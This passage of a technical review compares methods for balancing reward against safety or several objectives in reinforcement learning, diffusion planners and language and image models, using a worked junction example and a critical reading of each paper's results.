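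The baseline added the task and safety rewards before training its single critic. Saxena and colleagues compared it with VaDar at safety weights of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, keeping the task weight at 1. The two methods did about equally well at low safety weights. At 5 and above, the baseline's success rate fell almost to zero, while VaDar's declined moderately at 5 and remained above zero at 10. VaDar's results also varied less between training runs.

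Saxena and colleagues suggest that separate critics are easier to train because the safety weight doesn't change the rewards each critic learns from. With a single critic, a large weight makes the safety penalty dominate what the critic has to predict. They also claim that VaDar outperforms the baseline at the baseline's best weight, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that the two perform equally well at low weights. They report success rates only in plots.

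The two methods may also have differed in a second way, because VaDar's pseudocode caps the task critic's target at 15 and the baseline's has no cap. Without a cap, a reward of 5 on every step after completion can add up to 500 with the discount factor used, so the baseline may have had to learn much larger values. The equivalence proof doesn't cover capped critics. Each safety weight also had its own training run, so the experiment shows that VaDar tolerates a poorly chosen weight, but it doesn't show that a user can change the weight after training.

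The intermediate-goal experiments give stronger evidence that separate critics learn better. Saxena and colleagues froze a policy, let it propose four short action sequences at a time, and used a critic to choose among them. On a task where a robot hangs a tool on a frame, success rose from 32% to 77% with VaDar's critics and to 44% with a single critic trained on the final goal. Because the policy was frozen, the difference must come from the critics. However, intermediate goals mostly support one another, unlike safety and progress at the junction.

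### TORA's separate planners

*TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) keeps the objectives fully separate until the user sets the weights. It uses diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Here the models generate plans, each a sequence of future states, and another network computes the actions needed to move from one state to the next.

One method trains a reference planner on the whole log, then fine-tunes a copy for each objective. The fine-tuning uses pairs of segments from the log, labelled by which segment collected more reward on that objective. To generate a plan, the program runs all the planners at every denoising step and adds up their outputs, multiplied by the preference weights.

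The justification is the product identity in logarithmic form. A diffusion model's output approximates the score, which is the direction in which a plan's log-probability rises fastest. Taking logarithms turns the weighted product into a weighted sum, and the constants have zero gradient, so the score of the ideal mixture is the weighted sum of the planners' scores. Because each plan covers many future states, a planner could in principle choose Y over X when X leads to a conflict within the plan.

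The identity applies less directly with these labels, because they record which stretch is better but not by how much. At the junction, the safety labels would rank Wait above Creep and Creep above Rush. Safety scores of 10, 8 and 0 fit that ranking, but so do 10, 4 and 0. If the planners for both objectives learned a score of 8 for Creep, the mixture would favour it under equal weights, even though no weighting of the true returns selects it. A user's weights therefore apply to the scores learned in fine-tuning, which may differ from the true returns.

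TORA nevertheless did well on the expert D4MORL data. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its hypervolume was higher than that of every other method trained without preference weights, and on Swimmer it was slightly lower than the best of them. On Ant it reached 6.21 million, against 5.52 million for the runner-up. Compared with the figures from Zhu and colleagues, TORA was within 3% of the data-generating policies on all four tasks. MORvS(P), which trains with the weights, scored slightly higher than TORA on three of them.

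These tasks are a fairly easy test, because the reference planner has already been trained on D4MORL's many compromises between objectives before any mixing. The comparison also leaves out both versions of Hopper, where PEDA fell furthest short.

Li and colleagues also tried TORA on six simulated safety tasks, with one planner for reward and another for low cost. They tested a range of weight pairs on each task and kept the one with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit. The table compares the results with those of OASIS, an earlier diffusion method that takes the desired reward and cost as inputs. Li and colleagues scale costs so that the limit is 1.

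| Task | TORA reward | TORA cost | OASIS reward | OASIS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Both methods stay below the limit on average in every task. TORA earns more reward on the three Run tasks but much less on CarCircle and DroneCircle. Its cost on BallRun varies by 0.22 between seeds, so a single training run could easily exceed the limit. One also can't tell from the weights alone which settings are safe. Li and colleagues found out by trying them in a simulator, but doing the same on a road could cause harm.

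### Adding scores while the plan is still noisy

The identity TORA relies on holds for finished plans, but the program adds the scores while the plans still contain noise. Multiplying two distributions and then adding noise generally gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying.

The difference has the same form as the error in step-by-step mixing. Let x be a noisy plan and y the finished plan that it will become. The correct distribution of x equals the weighted product of the planners' noisy distributions, multiplied by

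∫ p₁(y | x)^w × p₂(y | x)^(1−w) dy

This is the overlap between the planners' predictions of the finished plan. Adding the scores leaves it out because each score assumes that its planner alone will remove the remaining noise, just as the safety policy assumed that it would make the second choice after X.

Suppose a single number describes each plan. The safety planner produces 0 in 99% of cases and 10 in the rest, while the progress planner produces 2 in 99% of cases and 10 in the rest. The only plan that both can produce is 10, so the exact product of their distributions puts all its probability there. But with heavy noise, each planner's distribution looks like one broad hump, and the summed scores pull the plan towards 1. As the noise shrinks, the pulls towards 0 and 2 balance, and almost every plan ends up near 1, which neither planner produces. Extra random moves at each noise level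 are unlikely to help, because the summed scores favour 1 over 10 until the noise's standard deviation falls to about 0.33, and by then a jump of nine units is extremely improbable.

The error is harmless when both planners' distributions are normal with the same spread, because adding noise before or after multiplying them gives the same result. In D4MORL, neighbouring compromises involve similar movements, which may be why TORA's plans worked despite the error. A car that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right would be a harder test, since the average of the two plans leads into the obstacle.

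### Mixing language models

TORA's idea of setting preferences after training comes from work on language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multi-objective decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the user's weights to combine next-token predictions from several models, each fine-tuned for a different reward.

Li and colleagues contrast language models, which they treat as single-step generators, with agents that make long sequences of decisions. But an answer of 500 tokens is also a sequence of 500 choices. If the rewards apply to the complete answer, the identity holds for complete answers but can fail for single tokens. For example, a model tuned for helpfulness and a model tuned for caution might both give a high probability to an opening sentence that can't lead to a good compromise, the first because a detailed answer can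 follow it and the second because a refusal can.

Language models make the error easier to correct because each model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the program can calculate the overlap at each token during generation. It can generate several complete answers, weight each by the product of its overlaps, and pick one with probability proportional to its weight. With enough answers, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches the exact product over complete answers. In the X-or-Y example, ten samples would include Y at least once 91% of the time. Long answers need many more samples, because small differences in overlap multiply over hundreds of tokens and a few answers end up with nearly all the weight.

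In 2023, Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups, a method that averages the models' parameters instead of their predictions. Generation then takes less compute, because the user runs one network instead of one per objective. The models should be fine-tuned from the same network. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, the network's raw outputs change almost in proportion to the parameters, so averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs. Averaging the outputs is equivalent to multiplying the next-token probabilities and has the same problem with later choices.

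Larger parameter changes add another error. For example, a network might output the product of its two parameters, which both start at 1. If fine-tuning for one reward changes them to (3, 1) and fine-tuning for another changes them to (1, 3), both fine-tuned networks output 3. The averaged parameters are (2, 2), which give an output of 4. Changing the preference weights therefore selects a different model on the path between the fine-tuned networks, and that model may behave differently from a mixture of their predictions.

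## Setting a limit on unsafe outcomes

A passenger may know how many collisions are acceptable without knowing which preference weight or tilt coefficient would keep a car below that number. Constrained reinforcement learning takes this limit as an input. The policy collects as much reward as it can while keeping the total of an unwanted quantity, called the cost, under the limit.

### A weight that adjusts itself

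Let R be a run's total reward and C its total cost. With a cost limit κ, the standard problem is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

where E is the average over the policy's runs. At the junction, take progress as the reward and 10 minus the safety score as the cost. Waiting then costs 0, creeping costs 6 and rushing costs 10.

Most methods work with the Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty:

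L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ × (E[C] − κ)

The multiplier λ is never negative and sets the penalty per unit of cost. For a given λ, the term λκ is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the highest weighted sum E[R] − λE[C]. The program improves the policy for the current λ and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β × (measured cost − κ))

Here β is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

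Suppose the limit on average cost at the junction is 6. Rushing scores 10 − 10λ, creeping 4 − 6λ and waiting 0. With λ fixed at 0.9, the car always rushes, and its cost of 10 exceeds the limit. With λ fixed at 1.1, it always waits, so it uses none of the allowance and makes no progress. At exactly 1, rushing and waiting tie, and every mixture of the two has the same weighted sum. The best mixture within the limit is to rush on 60% of drives and wait on the rest, which gives an average cost of 6 and an average progress of 6.

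Adjusting λ doesn't necessarily produce this mixture. With β = 0.01, λ rises by 0.04 whenever the car rushes and falls by 0.06 whenever it waits, so it hovers around 1. Over training, the car rushes about 60% of the time, but the final policy either always rushes or always waits. To meet the limit exactly, the developer would have to keep both policies and choose between them at random before each drive.

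The Lagrangian gives the right answer for averages when policies can randomise and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, as waiting does here. At the junction, the highest value of L is 10 − 4λ when λ is below 1 and 6λ when λ is above 1. The minimum of this over λ is 6, which matches the mixture's progress. If the car must always make the same choice, the best option within the limit is Creep, whose progress is 4. No value of λ selects Creep, because it is an unsupported point.

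### Using limits to fill gaps in a front

Limits can also help find compromises that training with weights missed. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) present C-MORL in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The method first trains a few policies, each with fixed preference weights. It then selects the policies whose neighbours on the Pareto front are farthest away and trains them further. Each step of this further training raises one objective, while the average return on every other objective must stay above a floor.

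In a test on a simulated walking robot, setting the floor at 90% of the latest policy's return worked slightly better than setting it lower. With this floor, a policy with average returns of 10 for safety and 5 for progress could give up one unit of safety to gain progress. The next step starts from the new policy, so repeated steps move along the front. The rule needs positive returns, because 90% of −10 is −9, which is higher than the policy's current return.

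C-MORL's main version avoids multipliers. For each floor, it adds the following term to the objective:

log(return − floor) / t

The logarithm goes to negative infinity as the return approaches the floor, which keeps the return above the floor during training. A larger t confines this effect to returns very close to the floor. With n objectives, the result is at most (n − 1)/t below the exact constrained optimum if the optimal policy's returns are strictly above every floor.

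C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on each of the ten benchmarks, which had up to nine objectives. Its lead was 18% on a three-objective hopping robot but only about 1% on a two-objective walking robot, well within the spread between runs. Choosing policies next to gaps instead of at random raised the hypervolume on a three-objective task from 3.91 × 10⁷ to 4.10 × 10⁷, but this increase was also smaller than the spread between runs.

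After training, C-MORL gives each user the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. Even if the floors had helped to find an unsupported compromise, it would therefore go unused unless the user could pick it from the list directly.

### A target reward and a cost limit together

Multiplier methods usually fix the limit before training, so changing it requires retraining. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains another difficulty, which arises when learning from a fixed log. If a network overestimates the reward of every policy by the same amount, the best policy stays the same. But the program compares the cost with a fixed number, so even a small error matters. If the network underestimated every cost at the junction by 1, the program would let the car rush on 70% of drives, for an average cost of 7 instead of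 6.

The Constrained Decision Transformer avoids the multiplier by taking a target reward and a target cost as inputs, along with the recent states and actions. It outputs a normal distribution from which the program draws the next action. *CORMA* (2026), a later method for several limits at once, describes how the program sets the first cost target from the user's safety budget and then subtracts costs as they occur, as it does with rewards.

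The user can still request an impossible pair, such as a progress of 10 at a cost of 6. The network might then sacrifice either number. To make the cost take priority, Liu and colleagues add artificial examples to the log:

1. Draw a cost at random from the range in the log.
2. Draw a reward higher than any logged run achieved at that cost.
3. Find the logged run with the highest reward among those that cost no more than the drawn amount.
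4. Add a copy of that run, with its reward and cost labels shifted so that they start at the drawn values.

When the request is for a progress of 10, the program copies Creep if the requested cost is 6 and Wait if it is 3. The network learns to respond to an excessive request with the best logged run that respects the limit. This method can select Creep, which the multiplier can't, because the program compares single runs instead of adding weighted averages.

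The relabelling assumes that a policy can reproduce any logged run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that lucky runs can mislead it, so they filter out rare runs with abnormally good results and draw replacements from a neighbourhood of the best run. But lucky runs are common at the busy road, where 90 of the 200 logged runs went straight across and arrived on time without a collision. A filter for outliers would keep all of them.

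Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, using logs from a safe learning algorithm whose cost limit rose gradually during training. The table gives averages over the tasks. A reward of 100 equals the best logged run, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| Same, without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 |
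| Same, without random actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Imitation of runs within the limit | 71.0 | 0.39 |
| Offline Q-learning with a multiplier (BCQ-Lag) | 79.5 | 2.67 |

Adding a cost input alone left the robots' cost far above the limit. The cost exceeded the limit on all five tasks without relabelling and on none with it. The effect of random actions is less clear, because a single task with a cost of 17.5 accounts for most of the 4.55 average. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues held the target cost fixed and raised the target reward. The actual cost stayed within the limit with relabelling but eventually exceeded it without relabelling.

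The log also affects how hard a limit is to meet. Liu and colleagues took two logs and removed the high-reward runs that broke the limit. The average cost of an ordinary Decision Transformer then fell from 3.58 to 0.97 times the limit, while its reward barely changed. At the junction, a similar cut would remove Rush, and any policy trained on the remaining runs would stay within a limit of 6.

### RCDT's three additions

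Training on logged actions makes the network match the target cost just as it matches the target reward, although the user wants as much reward as possible and only a ceiling on cost. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add this asymmetry to the Constrained Decision Transformer. Their method, RCDT, minimises

−Σ W × log π(a | s, targets) − η × E[Q(s, a)] + λ × E[Q_c(s, a)]

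The first term is the usual imitation of logged actions, except that each run has a weight W. The other terms use two more networks, Q and Q_c, which estimate the reward and cost that will follow an action drawn from the current policy.

The weight of a run with reward R and cost C is

W = exp(kR) / (1 + exp(γ(C − c)))

where c is a reference cost and k and γ set the sensitivity to reward and cost. The numerator is an exponential tilt towards high reward. The denominator has almost no effect on runs well below the reference cost, halves the weight of runs at it, and shrinks the weight exponentially beyond it. At the junction with k = 0.3, γ = 1 and c = 6, the weights are 1.0 for Wait, 1.7 for Creep and 0.4 for Rush. Creep's share of the training signal rises from 10% to 21%, which a joint tilt with positive coefficients could never achieve, because this formula gives little extra credit for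 safety below the reference cost.

Runs with the same totals have the same weight, so the weights cancel when the network predicts the first action for a pair of targets that the log contains. The car therefore doesn't necessarily creep twice as often. The weights can still help by making a limited network more accurate on good runs, or by changing how it responds to targets that no run reached.

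The Q-value term pushes the policy towards actions with higher expected reward, so that it doesn't just copy mediocre ones. The cost term counters this by penalising expected cost. Its coefficient λ follows the multiplier update above, with κ fixed at 10 in every experiment. The user's limit is used only as the initial cost target. Bai and colleagues therefore describe κ as a reference level for training rather than a hard limit. They also estimate the remaining cost from random points within runs. If cost builds up evenly, this averages about half the total, so a κ of 10 would correspond to a total cost of about 20.

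Their theory extends the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to pairs of reward and cost. α is now the share of logged runs that reached both targets, so the guarantee weakens when safe runs with high rewards are rare. The inequality limits how far average cost falls below its target, but safety requires a limit on how far it rises above. The same reasoning probably provides that limit too, because it restricts how often a run misses its targets.

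### Results at several limits

Bai and colleagues tested RCDT on 34 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of logged runs for safe reinforcement learning. Its Safety Gym tasks cover navigation and robots with speed limits, its Bullet Safety Gym tasks cover running and circling, and its MetaDrive tasks cover driving in traffic, with costs for collisions and leaving the road. The cost limits were 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gym and 10, 20 and 40 for the others. One RCDT policy per task handled all three limits. TraC, which learns to imitate desirable runs and avoid undesirable ones, had to be trained separately for each limit.

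Each cell gives the reward followed by the cost, averaged over the tasks and limits. A reward of 1 equals the best logged run.

| Method | Safety Gym | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe runs | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| TraC | 0.46 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 |
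| RCDT | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 |

RCDT earned more reward than the Constrained Decision Transformer at a lower average cost in all three groups, and the difference was largest in driving. Its average cost exceeded the limit on five of the 34 tasks, compared with 11 for the Constrained Decision Transformer and four for TraC. RCDT exceeded the limit most on a Safety Gym task with a circling car, where its cost was 2.46 times the limit.

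These scores can hide violations, because Bai and colleagues average the cost ratios instead of reporting each limit separately. A policy that ignored the limit and always had a cost of 16 would have ratios of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its average ratio of 0.93 would count as safe, although the policy exceeded the strictest limit by 60%. The results therefore don't show how closely RCDT follows a change in the limit.

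Bai and colleagues tested the three additions by removing one at a time on three robots with speed limits. The table shows reward and cost for two of the robots. On the third, a walking robot, every version scored between 0.78 and 0.80 with almost no cost.

| Version | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.22 |
| RCDT without the cost penalty | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.54 |
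| RCDT without the Q-value term | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.52 |
| RCDT without run weights | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Full RCDT | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.45 |

The penalty lowered the cost without reducing the reward, and the run weights also lowered the cost. But every version was within the limit, even without the penalty, so this experiment doesn't show that any of the additions is needed to meet a limit. The tasks where RCDT failed would have been a harder test.

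RCDT also stayed within the limit, on average, when Bai and colleagues removed some of the data for five speed-limited robots. With only the lowest-reward 60% of HalfCheetah runs, RCDT and the Constrained Decision Transformer earned equal reward, but RCDT's cost was 0.75 and the other's was 1.64. On Swimmer, the same cut reduced RCDT's reward to 0.43, compared with 0.63 for the Constrained Decision Transformer. With only the best and worst tenths of the Swimmer runs, RCDT's reward stayed at 0.68, but its cost doubled to 0.94.

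### An average, a probability or every run

A limit of 6 at the junction can mean several things, and each leads to a different policy.

| Limit | Best policy | Average progress | Drives costing more than 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 6 | Rush 60%, Wait 40% | 6.0 | 60% |
| At most 20% of drives above 6 | Rush 20%, Creep 80% | 5.2 | 20% |
| Every drive at most 6 | Creep 100% | 4.0 | 0% |

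The formal problems behind the Constrained Decision Transformer and RCDT constrain averages over runs, as do the floors in C-MORL, so none of them guarantees anything about a single drive. Multiplier methods can also limit the probability that a run breaks a rule if the cost is 1 for a run that breaks it and 0 otherwise, because the average cost is then the share of runs that break the rule.

At the busy road, each drive has at most one collision, so the average number of collisions per drive equals the probability of a collision. A limit of 5% allows the car to go straight across on half its drives, while a limit of zero requires the detour every time. A cost target of zero guarantees less than a cost limit of zero, because a return-conditioned policy can still copy runs that had zero cost only by luck.

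Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) show how to express a limit on every run in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They minimise the average shortfall below a minimum return g, E[max(0, g − G)], where G is a run's return. Runs above the minimum can't compensate for runs below it, so the average shortfall is zero only if the return reaches g with probability one. As with other non-linear scores, the state has to include the reward the policy has already collected.

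A learning agent was tested on a deterministic grid of 16 cells. The shortest route to an exit takes three steps and has a total reward of about −6. A longer route takes five steps and has a total reward of 0, and waiting in one corner earns 1 per step. The objective was to finish quickly, with a penalty of 50 for each unit by which the return fell below a set minimum.

| Minimum return | Average return | Average shortfall | Average steps | Steps needed |
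|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.62 | 0.05 | 10.8 | at most 10 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 0.14 | 11.0 | at most 9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 11.6 | at most 8 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 5.9 | 5 |
| −6 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 4.9 | 3 |
| −7 | −4.79 | 0.00 | 3.4 | 3 |

For minimum returns of 1, 2 and 3, the average return was above the minimum, so a limit on the average would have counted all three as successes even though some runs fell short. Saving steps didn't justify these misses. The penalty is 1 for an extra step and 50 per unit of shortfall, so only a shortfall below 0.02 would be worth accepting to save a step. The agent also stayed in the corner too long on average. At −6 it was too cautious and usually took the longer route, although the short one was allowed. The shortfall objective states the requirement exactly, but a learned policy may still fail to meet it.

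### What a tilt coefficient promises instead

A tilt coefficient doesn't determine the level of safety, because the number of collisions also depends on the state, the log and the network. In Rowe and colleagues' traffic simulator, for example, fine-tuning roughly doubled the collision rate at the same coefficient.

The two approaches are nevertheless closely related. The exponential tilt is the smallest change to the log that achieves a given average return, so k is the Lagrange multiplier for that average. A user can set k directly, which determines the average, or fix the average by setting a limit and have the program find k. To keep the average cost at the junction to at most 3, the program could raise the safety coefficient to about 0.1, where the average safety score is 7.

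If outcomes depend on chance or the network is inaccurate, the program would have to adjust k using measured rather than predicted costs, much as TORA was tested with different weights in a simulator. The resulting k would then enforce a limit on the average cost, but only for the traffic and the network used in those measurements.

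## Language and image models given several reward scores

A chatbot's answer can be treated as a run, with the prompt as the starting state and each token as an action. Reward models, networks trained to predict people's ratings, score the finished answer on objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Image generation can be treated the same way, with each finished picture getting one score per objective.

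Luck matters less in text generation than in driving, where other road users can turn a bad choice into a good outcome. The program adds each token to the text exactly as the model chose it, so luck enters only through the scores, for example when a careless rater gives a poor answer full marks.

### Target scores in the prompt

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method of this kind. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, a network learns to predict human ratings of several attributes and then rates a larger collection of answers. A language model then learns to produce each answer from the prompt and the answer's ratings. The network in *HelpSteer* predicts nine attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4.

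The user enters the desired ratings, but nothing in this training checks whether the model's answers earn them. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out this weakness and describes a successor, SteerLM 2.0. It samples several answers from the original model and trains a new one towards the distribution that follows from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt, ratings) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(ratings | prompt, answer)

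Return-conditioned policies use the same relation, except that here the last factor comes from the rating network instead of counts in a log. Answers that are unlikely to earn the requested ratings become rarer.

The correction can't help when no answer would earn the requested ratings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of asking for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. There may be no useful summary that short, in which case SteerLM's response is unpredictable. The same ratings would be reasonable for a question about the capital of France, so the possible targets depend on the prompt.

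*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the model it started from and had a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. SteerLM's format is still used as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tunes a model with 2.8 billion parameters on prompts that begin with a list of attributes and their levels.

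### Rewards-in-Context, from training to use

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) examine the trade-offs between objectives more closely in *Rewards-in-Context*. They used publicly available reward models to score every answer in a data set of 160,000 prompts with answers. After rescaling each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they wrote the scores next to the prompt, to one decimal place. They then trained Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce the answers.

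Few answers in the data scored highly on both objectives, so a further stage generates more. It sets the target for every reward except one to the maximum, draws the remaining target at random, and scores the answers. It discards an answer only if every score is at or below the 70th percentile. If two rewards were independent, 51% of answers would pass. An answer that is very helpful and very harmful would also pass, so the filter keeps the extremes of the front as well as the compromises.

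The model then trains on the surviving answers paired with their actual scores, so an answer that missed the requested scores becomes a correct example for the scores it did receive. MOGCSL couldn't get such examples from its fixed log.

The user enters preference weights, and a formula converts them into target scores. The formula maximises the weighted sum of the targets, each rescaled from 0 (the lowest score) to 1 (the highest), subject to a limit on how high the targets can be together. The table shows three versions for two objectives. Scores are in standard deviations from the mean and range from −4 to 4, approximately the range Yang and colleagues use.

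| Weights | Straight line | Circular limit (p = 2) | Default (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.7, 1.7 | 4, 4 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.6, −1.6 | 3.4, −0.8 | 4, 0.8 |
| 1, 0 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 | 4, −4 |

With equal weights, the straight line sets both targets at the average score, which may explain why it performed worst. The default sets both targets four standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about one answer in a billion would reach if the scores were independent and normally distributed. The circular limit sets much lower targets, yet it produced a very similar front to the default. This suggests that high targets push the model towards better answers in general rather than towards those exact scores.

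The formula's derivation also assumes that each score depends only on the request for that score. The limit on the combined requests is a mathematical choice and doesn't measure how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

### Varying helpfulness and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 prompts with a range of weights and plotted the average helpfulness and harmlessness for each setting. The method's front lay outside those of reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the rewards and rewarded soups, the method of averaging model parameters described earlier. It used 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for reinforcement learning at five settings and 623 for rewarded soups.

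The reward models that labelled the training data also produced all the scores in this comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned what those reward models reward, but not whether people would find its answers more helpful or less harmful.

It also doesn't show how closely the answers' scores match a requested pair. In a separate test with a single reward, requesting higher scores led to higher scores. With two rewards, the plots show the average scores against the user's weights, not against the targets in the prompt.

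The default formula shows whether changing one target affects the other objective. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 1, the helpfulness target stays at its maximum and only the harmlessness target falls. Yang and colleagues report that the outcomes for different weights don't dominate one another, so if harmlessness falls over this range, helpfulness must rise even though its target hasn't changed.

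Yang and colleagues warn that users can also deliberately request harmful answers, and they recommend additional checks and filters. A setting for dangerous behaviour is useful for testing in a traffic simulator, but it would be a vulnerability in a public chatbot. The same concern applies to the model in *Controllable Preference Optimization* by Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), since it also receives a preference score for each objective. Guo, Cui and colleagues want to limit how much helpfulness a model can lose when it is trained to be harmless.

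### Preference weights as an input

Directional Preference Alignment (Wang, Lin and colleagues) gives the model preference weights directly. With two objectives, the weights are a pair of numbers whose squares sum to one, and either can be negative. For example, the weights (0.8, −0.6) reward helpfulness and penalise verbosity. An answer rated 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity then gets a combined score of 20, while a shorter answer rated 60 and 40 gets 24.

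For each training prompt, the program draws five pairs of weights and generates 16 answers for each pair. It keeps the answer with the highest weighted score and fine-tunes the model to produce it when given those weights. The procedure repeats for four rounds. A SteerLM model generates the answers in the first round, which requires a model that can already vary its answers.

As with other weighted sums, the user can't request something impossible, but no weights select a compromise like Creep.

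Helpfulness and verbosity are positively correlated in these data, so by the covariance rule, pushing for more helpful answers also makes them longer. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore trained only with weights that penalise or ignore verbosity.

Wang, Lin and colleagues evaluated their model with two judges. One was their own reward model, which had also selected the training answers. It rated the model above SteerLM and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The other was GPT-4-turbo, a language model that played no part in the selection. It also preferred the model to SteerLM but rated it only about level with DPO. The researchers suggest that their model closely fits the reward model's preferences, which differ from GPT-4-turbo's. But GPT-4-turbo isn't neutral on this trade-off either, since language models used as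 judges tend to prefer long answers.

The choice of judge still matters in newer work. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores helpfulness and verbosity with the reward model from the 2024 method. It also measures how often the language model assigns a higher probability to the answer that raters preferred in held-out comparisons.

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, make the network's parameters depend on the reward weights. Their method keeps a separate copy of some layers for each reward and averages the copies according to the user's weights. Rewarded soups averages models only after training each one separately. Conditional Language Policy also averages during training, so the network is trained on the kinds of trade-offs that users will request. Each training step draws random reward weights,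 averages the copies, generates an answer and updates the copies according to the weighted reward.

In tests on summarisation, one reward measured factual consistency and favoured short summaries, while the other two favoured longer ones. Copying either the whole network or only its attention layers gave better compromises than rewarded soups across most of the Pareto front. A model that received the weights in its prompt also generally beat rewarded soups, but its outcomes clustered together, so users had little control over the trade-off.

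These fronts are measured with the rewards used in training. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a language model used as a separate judge, also rated the method's summaries as better and more responsive to the weights than those of competing methods. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues prove that mixing separately trained policies can work almost perfectly when the policies are similar but can fail when they differ, which is consistent with the role of overlap in the earlier X-or-Y example.

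### MIRO's seven scores

In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on several scores from the start, instead of fine-tuning an existing one. They scored 16 million images with seven reward models, which cover aesthetics, human preferences, agreement between image and caption, and scientific accuracy. For each reward, they sorted the scores into bins containing equal numbers of images, so a target acts as a percentile. On a scale from 0 to 1, a user who sets the aesthetic target to 0.625 is requesting an image that scores higher than about 62% of the training images.

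The generator turns random noise into an image in small steps, much as TORA's planners do. At each step, the network predicts the direction of change twice, once with high target scores s⁺ and once with low ones s⁻. The program combines the predictions as

(1 + ω) × v(s⁺) − ω × v(s⁻)

where ω sets the strength of this guidance. With ω at 0, the program uses only the prediction for high scores. Larger values push the image further from what the network expects of low-scoring images. By default, every high target is 1 and every low target is 0.

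The user can also direct the guidance at one reward by leaving that reward's low target at 0 and setting all other targets, high and low, to 1. The two predictions then differ only because of that reward. Dufour and colleagues illustrate this with sample images, which don't show how much the other six scores change.

### Guidance as a tilt

MIRO's central theorem describes guidance as sampling from a tilted distribution:

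p_ω(x | c) ∝ p(x | c, s⁺) × ( p(s⁺ | x, c) / p(s⁻ | x, c) )^ω

Here x is the image and c the caption. The ratio gives the odds that the image has all the high scores rather than all the low ones. Doubling these odds multiplies the image's weight by 2^ω.

To see where this comes from, apply Bayes' rule to the odds. They are proportional to p(x | c, s⁺) / p(x | c, s⁻), so the tilted distribution is proportional to

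p(x | c, s⁺)^(1+ω) / p(x | c, s⁻)^ω

Taking the logarithm turns the exponents into the multipliers 1 + ω and −ω, which are the ones in the guidance formula.

The tilt is joint because the odds concern all seven scores together. It depends on how likely the image is to reach certain bins, whereas the exponential tilts described earlier depend on the size of the image's scores.

The argument holds exactly for the noisy images at any single step, but generally not for the finished images. It would hold for those only if the tilted distributions at successive steps described noisier and noisier versions of the same finished images. TORA's summed scores have the same problem.

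The proof also converts the network's predictions into gradients of log-probability incorrectly. Let t be the noise level, from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The difference between the two predictions should equal −t/(1 − t) times the gradient of the log-odds, but the proof uses −(1 − t) as the factor. The theorem still holds at each noise level with the correct factor. The appendix concludes that guidance has little effect early on and the most effect near the end, but the correct factor implies the opposite.

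### Correlated rewards

A finished image either has the requested scores or doesn't, because a reward model always gives the same image and caption the same score. The odds of getting those scores are therefore useful only while the image is still noisy and could turn out in different ways. At that stage, the scores can be strongly correlated, because a noisy image that might become beautiful might also become one that people prefer.

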